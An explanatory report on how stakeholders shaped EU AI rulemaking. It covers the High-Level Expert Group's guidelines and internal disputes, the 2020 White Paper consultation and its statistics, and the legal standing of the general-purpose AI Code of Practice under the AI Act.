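# Stakeholder consultation in EU AI rulemaking, from the 2020 White Paper to the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

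## What were the channels, and how can influence be measured?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began gathering outside views on AI policy in 2018, three years before it proposed the law. It was still gathering them in 2025, when it published a Code of Practice for companies that develop the models behind chatbots and similar products. Companies, trade associations, campaign groups, academics and private citizens could all take part in some way over those seven years, but how and when they could do so varied a good deal.

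### How an EU law is made

Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then each examine the text and may amend it in stages called "readings". The law passes if both agree on the same wording and fails if they never do. There can be up to three readings, but the Parliament calls the last stage an exception for very difficult files. In the 2019–2024 term, when the AI Act passed, every file ended in the first reading or early in the second.

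The speed comes from trilogues, closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text. According to Parliament's research service, the share of first-reading agreements was 89% in 2014–2019 and 86% in the following term (EPRS, 2025). In the early years of trilogues, Parliament's negotiators did not have to report back to their committees.

Outsiders can try to influence a law at each stage, though access gets harder. Before there is a proposal, the Commission drafts the text and invites advice through expert groups and public consultations. Changes are easy to make at this point because nobody has yet defended a text in public. Once the proposal is out, anyone may send the Commission written feedback, but Parliament and the Council now make the decisions. Lobbyists take position papers, and often ready-made amendments, to the rapporteur (the member of Parliament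 who leads on the file), the rapporteur's counterparts in the other political groups, and the national ministries whose officials negotiate in the Council. During trilogues, an outsider needs a negotiator who is willing to talk. Many laws leave their detail to guidelines, technical standards or codes, so a further stage opens after adoption, and this stage mattered a great deal for the most capable AI models.

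### The channels, 2018 to 2025

| Dates | Channel | Who could take part | What it fed into |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 to July 2020 | High-Level Expert Group | 52 experts of the Commission's choosing | Advice to the Commission on AI ethics and policy |
| 19 February to 14 June 2020 | White Paper consultation | Anyone, through an online questionnaire or written input | The Commission's proposal of April 2021 |
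| 2021, after the April proposal | Feedback on the proposal | Anyone, in writing | The debate in Parliament and Council |
| 2021 to 2023 | Lobbying of Parliament and Council | Anyone who could win a hearing | Amendments, negotiating positions and the trilogues |
| July to September 2024 | Consultation for the Code | Anyone with an interest in the rules for models | The first draft of the Code |
| September 2024 to July 2025 | Plenary for the Code | About 1,000 stakeholders whom the AI Office admitted | The Code of 10 July 2025 |

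The AI Office, in the last row, is the Commission department that organised the drafting and now enforces the rules on models. The Commission picked the members of the expert group, but anyone could reply to the consultations or lobby. The consultation on the White Paper, a policy paper that set out options for regulation, drew over 1,200 replies to its questionnaire, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) page. The respondents included citizens from inside and outside the EU, member states, companies, academics and civil society organisations. The channels now also include a standing Advisory Forum, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it elected its first co-chairs in November 2026.

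Only for the Code does the law assign roles to participants. Under the third paragraph of Article 56, as reproduced in the unofficial online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office may invite model providers (the companies that develop the models) and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of codes. Civil society organisations, academics, independent experts and downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model) "may support the process". The fourth paragraph, however, requires the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, to aim for codes that take due account of the interests of all parties, including the people whom AI affects. The AI Office could therefore find some support in the text for treating model providers differently, as could critics who objected.

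### Risk tiers and general-purpose models

The AI Act mainly regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine illegal practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, since December 2026, apps that generate nude images of people without their consent. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Makers may sell these systems if they meet requirements including risk management, data quality and human oversight, though the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The third level requires transparency, so people must be able to learn that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems face no requirements. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, this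 last group was estimated at 85% of AI systems when the Commission was preparing its proposal.

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is hard to fit into such a scheme because it can perform many different tasks and has no single use to classify. The same model may end up in a homework helper and in a tool for screening job applicants. Legally, the model is not an AI system itself, but it becomes part of one when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

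The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while Parliament and Council were still amending the proposal, and both then drafted rules for the technology behind it. Article 53 of the Act applies to providers of all GPAI models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. They must keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Their providers must test the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations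 (arithmetic steps).

A provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them. Lawmakers had little time to add this detail and good reason to fear that detailed rules would become outdated quickly. The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. These take years to write, and the duties for models were to apply from 2 August 2025. A code of practice could be ready sooner, and Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force.

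In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Neither Parliament nor Council had asked for codes of practice in its negotiating position, and the idea entered the law during the trilogues. The Commission had therefore not asked the public about it in the 2020 and 2021 consultations. *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical commentary published by MediaLaws, describes the provisions as a last-minute compromise that left much of the real content to secondary documents. That reading is harsh, but it explains why a voluntary text attracted so much lobbying.

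### What signing the Code does in law

A provider that signs the Code may use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. It gains no formal presumption that it complies.

Article 53(4) distinguishes between codes of practice and harmonised standards (current official wording in European Commission, *Article 53*). Providers may rely on codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a harmonised standard gives providers a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Providers that use neither an approved code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Article 55(2) sets out the same arrangement for models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

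A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption, whereas a signatory of the Code can offer its adherence as evidence, which the Commission may find insufficient. Crowell's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, quotes the drafters' statement in the Code that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

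Commentators do mix the two up. MediaLaws states that signatories obtain "a presumption of compliance with the AI Act" and calls the Code voluntary yet legally binding. Both statements are wrong. The mistake is understandable, since the sentences on codes and standards stand side by side in the same paragraph, but lawmakers have since removed any doubt. In recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, which amended the AI Act, they wrote that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital cites Article 54(2) alongside Article 53(4), apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

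Under Article 56 as it stood in 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board jointly assessed whether the Code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page confirms that they found it adequate. The Commission could also have given a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. The 2026 amendment abolished that power and made the Commission the sole assessor, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, so even companies that disliked the idea of a code had reason to help write one.

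The practical benefits of signing are larger than the legal ones. The European Commission explains in its guidance on signing that enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they keep to the Code. Other providers must report their measures and explain why these suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code's wording can therefore become a standard for judging even a company that refused to sign. Providers can also sign only some chapters. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

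The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that fell short of the Code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. It expected providers either to have signed the Code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way.

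### Three ways of judging influence

A stakeholder has influenced a text if it would have been different without their input. That other version does not exist, so influence has to be inferred from indirect signs, three of which are in common use.

The simplest measure is presence, meaning who took part and how many of each kind. For the Code, the European Commission counts over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. But a head count treats a silent listener the same as someone whose paragraph went into the draft. MediaLaws puts the working groups at about 300 members each, with ten preselected speakers per meeting. Numbers also reflect money and staff, since an association with a Brussels office can answer every questionnaire, while a small charity may have to choose one. The Commission publishes most of the totals and has an interest in showing that its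 process was broad.

Access is a closer sign of influence: who could speak directly to the people writing the text, how often, and before which decisions. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs (the independent experts who wrote the Code), and MediaLaws objects that civil society organisations and academics had no equivalent. But a meeting only gives a company the chance to influence the text. Officials may invite a company because they need technical facts that it alone has, or to refuse its requests in person. The records are also incomplete, since phone calls and chance conversations are seldom documented. And a firm powerful enough for officials to anticipate its objections may have influence with hardly any meetings.

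Preference attainment is a measure from lobbying research. The researcher lists the requests in an actor's position paper and checks how closely the final text matches each one. Actors with more matches score higher. Unlike the other two measures, this one covers what became law, but it cannot establish whether the actor caused the matches.

Suppose that a draft law obliges companies to report serious incidents "promptly". A patients' group asks for a limit of ten days, a trade association asks for sixty, and the final text says ten. On a preference-attainment score, the group has won outright and the association has lost badly. Yet officials may have chosen ten days before reading either letter, because another law already used that figure. The group would then have got the same result without responding. Or officials may have privately planned a limit of two days until the association persuaded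 them to allow ten, in which case only the association influenced the limit. The public record, which consists of the draft, the two letters and the final text, would be the same in each case.

The measure has other weaknesses. Actors may ask for more than they want. They may also ask for things they already expect to get, which inflates their score. A simple count gives a changed comma the same weight as a deleted obligation. The measure also misses private requests and proposals that someone blocked before any draft appeared. The omission of blocked proposals matters most for well-connected actors, who may have most of their influence at that stage.

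A match between a stakeholder's request and a change in the text is stronger evidence of influence when the request came first, when only one side had asked for the change, and when the new text repeats unusual wording from the request or the drafters explain why they made the change. Checking this requires successive versions of the text. The chairs of the Code of Practice published three drafts before the final Code, so readers can compare each round of requests with the next version. This comparison is much harder for the AI Act's trilogues, which were held in private.

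## What did the High-Level Expert Group change?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) published a draft of its main text in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019, and an even earlier draft leaked. Readers can compare these versions to see some of what the members added and removed. The group could only advise, so its effect on the AI Act also depended on how much of its advice the Commission included in the proposal.

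### Who sat in the group

The Commission published a call for members on 9 March 2018 and closed it a month later. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the official register entry, the group was to recommend policy, propose ethics guidelines and help the Commission reach a wider public. The entry also mentions help with preparing legislation. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) reports that the Commission appointed 52 experts from 28 countries in June 2018, 44% of them women. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she saw its work firsthand and has some reason to defend it.

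Membership shifted over the two years, as the Commission drew on a reserve list to replace people who left. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told Parliament that the group ended with 50 members, of whom 23 came from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. Only six of those ten represented civil society. Other counts differ slightly. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, presented slides at the European Parliament in March 2019 that listed the original 52 as 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger, 2019). EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56, with 26 from business, probably because it includes replacements. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, also gives 26 for business, but out of 52,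 because it counts trade associations along with companies.

Business therefore held about half the seats, however they are counted. *Laying down the law on AI*, by Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a seat in the group, exaggerates in describing a business majority, but its complaint that civil society had only a handful of seats is accurate. Breton explained the composition by saying that the group had to cover research, investment and many branches of the economy, and so needed companies of different types and sizes.

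The European Trade Union Confederation joined the High-Level Expert Group only when one of its member unions gave up a place. The Commission had published selection criteria with its call for applications, although the confederation's representative, Thiébault Weber, told EUobserver that nobody knew them. Outsiders cannot check how the Commission applied the criteria. EUobserver also reports that internal documents at first provided for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

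A member's sector is also only a rough guide to their interests. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, ran a laboratory funded by Google and Microsoft. While in the group, he also joined a Google advisory council, which the company scrapped a week after announcing it. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both men said the money did not affect their advice. Access Now also takes money from technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has studied such funding, argues that it can have influence without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the industry are less likely to apply for the posts it funds.

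The Commission required experts who joined in a personal capacity to be free of conflicts of interest and to declare their interests, whereas representatives of companies and associations were there to represent those organisations. Breton told Parliament that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations, but it refused a request to release them on the grounds that they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members declared their funding, or why officials considered it harmless.

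### Four documents and an open forum

The European Commission lists four deliverables. The group completed the first two in its first year and the others after the Commission had extended its mandate by a year:

- The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019 contain four ethical principles, seven requirements for AI systems and a list of questions with which developers can check their own work.
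- The *Policy and Investment Recommendations* of 26 June 2019 advise the EU and its member states on subjects from research funding to regulation.
- The *Assessment List* of 17 July 2020 is a revised version of the questions, which organisations had tried out during the second half of 2019.
- The *Sectoral Considerations* of 23 July 2020 apply the recommendations to healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector.

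Members sometimes interpreted their joint work differently. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, announced in its press release *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) that the group had found Europeans to be well protected from harm caused by AI. Later in the release, it attributed that view to participants in the group's workshops.

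The public could contribute to the work of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the group steered. Anyone could register, and over 4,000 people did. In December 2018 the group posted its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) there for comment and received over 500 responses in six weeks. It later published a summary of the main criticisms and its answers to them.

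The group changed the text in response to several of these criticisms. Many respondents thought the draft blurred the line between ethics and law, as if obeying the law were one more voluntary principle. The group set up a small legal task force, and the final version lists lawful, ethical and robust as separate requirements for trustworthy AI. Respondents also asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Smuha describes both changes as answers to the comments, so the forum's influence on them is fairly well documented.

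The consultation had less effect where opinion was divided. Some respondents found the draft too pessimistic about AI, and others found it too optimistic. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington and Brussels that promotes data-driven innovation, took the first view in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It asked the group to drop transparency and explainability as requirements, arguing that they would rule out some accurate algorithms. The group kept transparency as one of its seven final requirements.

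### The red lines

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out entirely. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are machines. Since Bergmann worked for a company, the idea did not come from the group's philosophers alone.

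The term "red lines" disappeared early. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's note on the consultation, reports that a leaked draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory" under a heading on red lines. The draft that the group published in December 2018 covers much the same subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", and warns that members had not agreed how serious the concerns were. The wording under the heading is also cautious. It accepts scoring in limited areas such as schools or driving licences, if the procedure is transparent and, ideally, people can opt out, and it adds that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage. In the final Guidelines, the concerns come at the very end, next to examples of the good that AI can do.

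Metzinger blamed the companies. EUobserver reports that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive who also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, told him to delete every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. By Metzinger's account, industry members had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. She said that industry members, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, played down the risks, and that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Access Now says it too had pushed for red lines inside the group. When the Guidelines appeared, it asked the Commission to draw them instead.

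Industry members said little in reply. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not answer EUobserver's questions, though EUobserver quotes her praise for "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". Google's representative did not respond either. In the 2020 DIGITALEUROPE release, Bonefeld-Dahl conceded that the work had not always been simple, but said experts from industry and civil society had made great strides.

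The change of wording is well documented, because the published draft can be compared with Freshfields' description of the leaked one. The evidence for the threat to walk out is Metzinger's account, with some support from Pachl. The threat is plausible because the group's rules called for consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Smuha argues that this prevented any one camp from imposing its views. That is true of adding text, but a consensus rule also lets a determined minority keep text out, and the Commission could hardly have presented guidelines for AI companies after the companies had left. Civil society members had the same power to refuse. They could also have written dissenting opinions, but none did, and every member signed the guidelines, including Metzinger.

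Companies did not always get their way. When Google's representative proposed copying a passage from Google's ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused. The final Guidelines also kept part of the idea of red lines. They describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and they conclude that an AI system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Developers still have to decide which systems this applies to, whereas a list of prohibited uses would have told them.

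Metzinger drew a wider conclusion, accusing industry of "ethics washing", or cultivating debates about ethics to delay or replace regulation. He still called the Guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though a compromise he was not proud of, in a newspaper article quoted by Haggstrom (2019) in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Floridi answered critics of this kind in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, where he disclosed that Google had funded some of his research. He argued that ethics can help prepare legislation and guide conduct that the law does not cover, and that a single European benchmark would stop companies from choosing whichever of more than 70 rival sets of principles suited them.

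The charge of delay has some merit. The group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late, and Klöver and Fanta note that this suited companies that were in no hurry for binding rules. But the Guidelines did not replace legislation. Eleven weeks after publishing them, the group advised the EU to consider mandatory duties for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. That summer Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office.

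### The section on long-term risks

A second dispute ended with the deletion of a half-page on "potential longer-term concerns" from the December 2018 draft. This time, industry does not seem to have been responsible. The passage carried an even stronger warning that members disagreed, and it named three developments that seemed remote at the time. The first was artificial consciousness, which might cause machines to suffer on a large scale. The second was AI that forms its own moral judgements and acts on them, which would make it harder to hold humans responsible. The third was artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle any intellectual task) that improves itself without supervision. According to the draft, such a system could drift from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully, because nothing guarantees that its goals would survive repeated redesign.

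Without predicting any of these developments, the draft argued that a low probability does not justify ignoring a very large harm, and that the EU should therefore fund research to reduce the uncertainty. The final Guidelines mention them only in a footnote, which reports that some members count them among the long-term risks and many others consider them unrealistic.

According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum had threatened to resign if the section on long-term risks stayed. Their article gives no source for the claim and no reply from Floridi or Dignum. Both were academics, which fits Smuha's observation that disagreement on this subject often did not divide companies from everyone else. Members argued about the section until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserve study in general, she writes, but they disagreed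 about whether these particular risks were real. The public comments were divided in the same way, so the consultation could not settle the matter. Haggstrom, a Swedish researcher outside the group, had helped Metzinger with text for the Guidelines in the final months, but none of that text appeared in the final version.

The Commission's 2021 proposal also left out general-purpose models, so anyone who wanted EU law to cover the dangers of highly capable AI had to make their case again.

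### From seven requirements to legal duties

The strongest evidence of the group's influence is the Commission's use of its seven requirements. The Commission endorsed all seven in a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published on the same day as the Guidelines. Smuha points out that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and rarely devotes such a paper to the work of one. The White Paper of February 2020 listed the requirements again. It also reported that, according to feedback on them, existing law already reflected several, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. A large part of the new duties addressed those gaps.

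| HLEG requirement, April 2019 | White Paper's ideas for high-risk AI, February 2020 | Duties for high-risk AI in the proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and accuracy | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; risk management |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on training data, including privacy | Data quality and governance; privacy left mainly to existing law |
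| Transparency | Information for users | Instructions and information for users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Representative training data | Checks of the data for bias |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | No specific duty | No duty; voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Record-keeping; checks before sale | Documentation, logs and checks before sale |

EUobserver counts five of the group's seven requirements in the proposal. That count depends on how strictly one reads the requirements, since a check for biased data covers only part of what the group meant by fairness. The proposal clearly leaves out societal and environmental wellbeing, which the Commission dismissed in a footnote as "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". This was also the only requirement the group had added after its own consultation. The draft had ten requirements,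 and the final version merged eight of them into four pairs, kept transparency and accountability, and added wellbeing.

It is unclear how far the match proves the group's influence, because the group did not invent the requirements. Its members started from a statement by an older Commission advisory body on ethics, and Floridi's separate AI4People project supplied some of the principles. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted similar principles, also under the label of trustworthy AI. Some of the group's members also sat on the OECD's expert group, in which the Commission took part. Officials might well have written duties on data, documentation and human oversight without the 52 experts. The group's more distinctive contribution was probably to gather these ideas in one list, with the agreement of companies that would later find it awkward to object to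 them.

The group's June 2019 advice on regulation also resembles the later law. ALLAI, whose founders worked on the advice, summarises it in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, which includes a call for new rules based on the level of risk. Smuha says the group also wanted the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditability and oversight before systems come into use. The White Paper proposed checks on high-risk systems before sale, and the 2021 proposal wrote them into a draft law. DIGITALEUROPE, which favoured a risk-based approach, says the group's first two documents influenced the White Paper.

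Two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, saw it very differently. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without any direct input from the group. It had not waited for the group's final results, and members learned of the paper's contents from the press. They liked the paper's emphasis on sustainability and the checks before sale, but objected that these checks would apply only in high-risk sectors. They also objected that the paper did not address autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had called in 2018 for a treaty against them.

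Part of their disappointment was about university funding. The group had recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and the Commission ignored it. Metzinger sat in the group on behalf of the European University Association, which represents some 850 universities, so he too spoke for an interest. The complaint about procedure is harder to discount. The Commission's statement that the group's recommendations "served as resources" for the White Paper does not contradict it, because officials can use a published report without consulting the group that wrote it.

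### Scoring and mass surveillance

The June 2019 recommendations went further than the Guidelines. The group asked the EU to ban large-scale scoring of individuals and to refrain from disproportionate mass surveillance. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI*, a lawyers' summary, notes that the request on surveillance covered commercial as well as government purposes, and that the group also wanted AI systems to disclose that they are not human. The recommendations also brought back the term "red lines", which the EU was to define in discussion with stakeholders. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed the scoring ban and the call for limits on biometrics, but criticised the document's main aim of spreading AI through the economy as fast as possible.

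The group largely got what it asked for on scoring. The 2021 proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities, and the final Act extends the ban to private companies. The group's request on surveillance had a much weaker result. The Act bans particular techniques, such as live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions, but it does not prohibit mass surveillance in general.

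The Act also covers, in some form, most of the list that Metzinger and Bergmann drew up in 2018, including their objection to AI systems that pass for human. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because the Act does not apply to military AI. The group may not deserve all the credit. The White Paper contained no list of prohibited uses, so the Commission added the bans to its plans between February 2020 and April 2021. The public consultation on the White Paper took place in that period, and the group disbanded the month after the consultation closed. By then, many others were also asking for prohibitions.

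## What did the White Paper consultation show, and how was it used?

The White Paper consultation opened on 19 February 2020, the day the Commission published the paper, and closed on 14 June. Anyone could reply, in any of the EU's official languages. The Commission published the individual replies, so outsiders can compare what each kind of respondent wanted with what it proposed ten months later.

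### The questionnaire and its respondents

The European Commission asked how to support the development and use of AI, how to regulate it, and how to adapt the rules on safety and liability (who pays when a product causes harm). Much of the questionnaire consisted of closed questions. Respondents rated six concerns, including that AI may endanger safety, breach fundamental rights or take actions that nobody can explain, on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). They used the same scale to rate six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and good training data.

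A weakness of these ratings is that respondents could call every concern and every requirement very important, because the questions did not require them to choose between, say, closer oversight and lower costs. The French aerospace company Thales had a different objection, complaining that the consultation seemed to emphasise concerns more than opportunities (quoted in Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, *AI Regulation in the European Union*, 2023).

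Respondents could also answer 18 free-text questions and attach a position paper. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) analysed 6,667 free-text answers and 408 position papers for the Commission. Andrea Renda, who led the project, had been a member of the High-Level Expert Group.

Published totals differ because they count different things. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, gives 1,215 contributions, and Tallberg and colleagues count 1,216. AENEAS, an electronics industry association, explains in *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) that the larger figure of over 1,250 includes position papers sent in without a questionnaire.

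The 1,215 contributions came from 406 citizens, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations (including 22 trade unions), 152 academic and research institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others. Business sent 29% of the contributions, which is well below its share of seats in the expert group but more than twice what civil society sent.

Some respondents coordinated their answers. EDRi's *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”* (2020), a guide from a network of digital rights organisations, suggested replies that put human rights first. Renda and colleagues noticed partly coordinated answers from NGOs on who should assess AI systems. There is nothing improper about this, and a trade association does much the same when it writes one reply for hundreds of members. But it makes the number of replies a poor guide to how many people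 hold a view.

### Support for new rules, disagreement about their reach

Only 3% of respondents considered current legislation sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*. A new regulatory framework was the choice of 42%, while 33% wanted changes to current legislation to close gaps.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of options behind the proposal, gives a much higher 16% for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), but this is probably an error. It also reports that SMEs made up 13% of respondents who gave that answer, which would be about five firms. Its other figures imply that around 80 SMEs took part, so the true share is probably nearer 6%.

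*Commission*, a short note on the results, reports that 90% of participants feared violations of fundamental rights (Wahl, 2020). However, respondents only rated how important the concern was, and a person can consider a risk important without expecting the harm to happen. The six legal requirements were just as popular. Between 55% and 72% of respondents rated each one "very important", with clear liability and safety rules at the top, and no more than 3% called any of them unimportant.

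On liability, 60.7% wanted to revise the EU's Product Liability Directive to cover risks from certain AI applications, and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI. The Commission left liability to a separate initiative, so these answers had little effect on the AI Act. Respondents disagreed even less about the proposals for supporting AI. Action on skills ranked highest, with 90% rating it important or very important.

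The memorandum describes stakeholders as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That summarizes the answers fairly but omits respondents' disagreement about how far the rules should reach. When the Commission asked whether to limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, 42.5% agreed and 30.6% had doubts.

The position papers show the reasons for these doubts more clearly. Renda and colleagues extracted up to three main arguments from each paper, so their counts are minimums. The most common complaint, made in at least 74 of the 408 papers and by every type of stakeholder, was that the White Paper's definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed improvement. Many stakeholders found a simple division into high and low risk too crude, and at least six papers recommended the five risk levels that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

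The groups differed on other subjects. At least 24 business papers called the expert group's definition of AI too broad, while five called it too narrow. Among NGOs, four called it too broad and eight too narrow. Businesses were divided over a voluntary quality label for low-risk AI. Most of the business associations that mentioned it were sceptical, while most of the large companies were in favour. Only 17% of business papers explicitly mentioned the cost of compliance.

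### How far business differed from everyone else

Tallberg and colleagues used the closed questions to measure the gap between the views of business and other organisations. They expected business to give more weight to innovation and other organisations more weight to protection. They also expected a wider gap in countries with stronger AI industries, where companies have more to gain from a common market and other groups have more experience of the technology's problems.

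The study started with the 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. That left 505 organisations: 201 companies and business associations, 109 NGOs (including consumer organisations), 85 academic institutions and 110 others. The last group combines trade unions with public authorities, even though the study is about non-state actors, which it defines as unaffiliated with any government.

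The researchers averaged each organisation's six ratings of concern into one score and its six ratings of legal requirements into another, which they call regulatory stringency. Both scores run from 1 to 5. The researchers then used linear regressions to estimate the average score of each group. Because some organisations skipped questions, the main regressions cover between 404 and 427 organisations.

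| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Regulatory stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business scored 0.47 points lower than academic institutions on concern and 0.36 points lower on stringency. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gaps are modest, and the type of organisation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in either score. The average business respondent still placed mandatory requirements above 4 on a scale that ends at 5, so the paper's conclusion that business preferred "lax" regulation is true only by comparison.

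The gap between business and academic institutions also varied by question. The gap in concern was smallest for the danger to safety, where business scored 0.24 points lower, and much larger for actions that nobody can explain (0.60 points lower) and inaccurate AI (0.58). Among the requirements, the largest gap was over human oversight, at 0.55 points.

To test the effect of national industries, the researchers used the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators such as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding. In countries at the bottom of the index's ten-point scale, the regression predicts that business will score 0.3 points below other organisations on concern. The predicted gap grows to about 0.9 points at the top of the scale, because business becomes less concerned and the others become more so. For stringency, it grows from about 0.2 to 0.8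 points. The researchers treat both results as support for their theory, but only the one for concern is statistically significant by the usual test (a probability below 5% that chance alone would produce it).

A further comparison, between technology companies and other businesses, is unreliable as published. In the text, technology companies are 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, but in the appendix's regression table they score 0.4 points higher, so one of the two has the labels reversed. The difference is not statistically significant, and the two groups had similar views on regulation.

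The main finding is more robust. It held in separate analyses of each question, after controlling for differences between countries, after adding organisations from outside the EU, and after excluding organisations based in Belgium, where many lobby groups have their offices. None of these checks accounts for the coordination among NGOs. If several of them followed the same guide, their replies are not independent opinions, and the regressions overstate the precision of the NGO average.

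The study measures what organisations said they wanted, so it cannot show whether any of them influenced the law. It also covers only those that chose to reply and gave their names. The study is cautious about generalising beyond the participants, since nobody knows the full population of organisations with a stake in AI. The average scores also don't show what a respondent would have traded away, which a negotiator would need to know.

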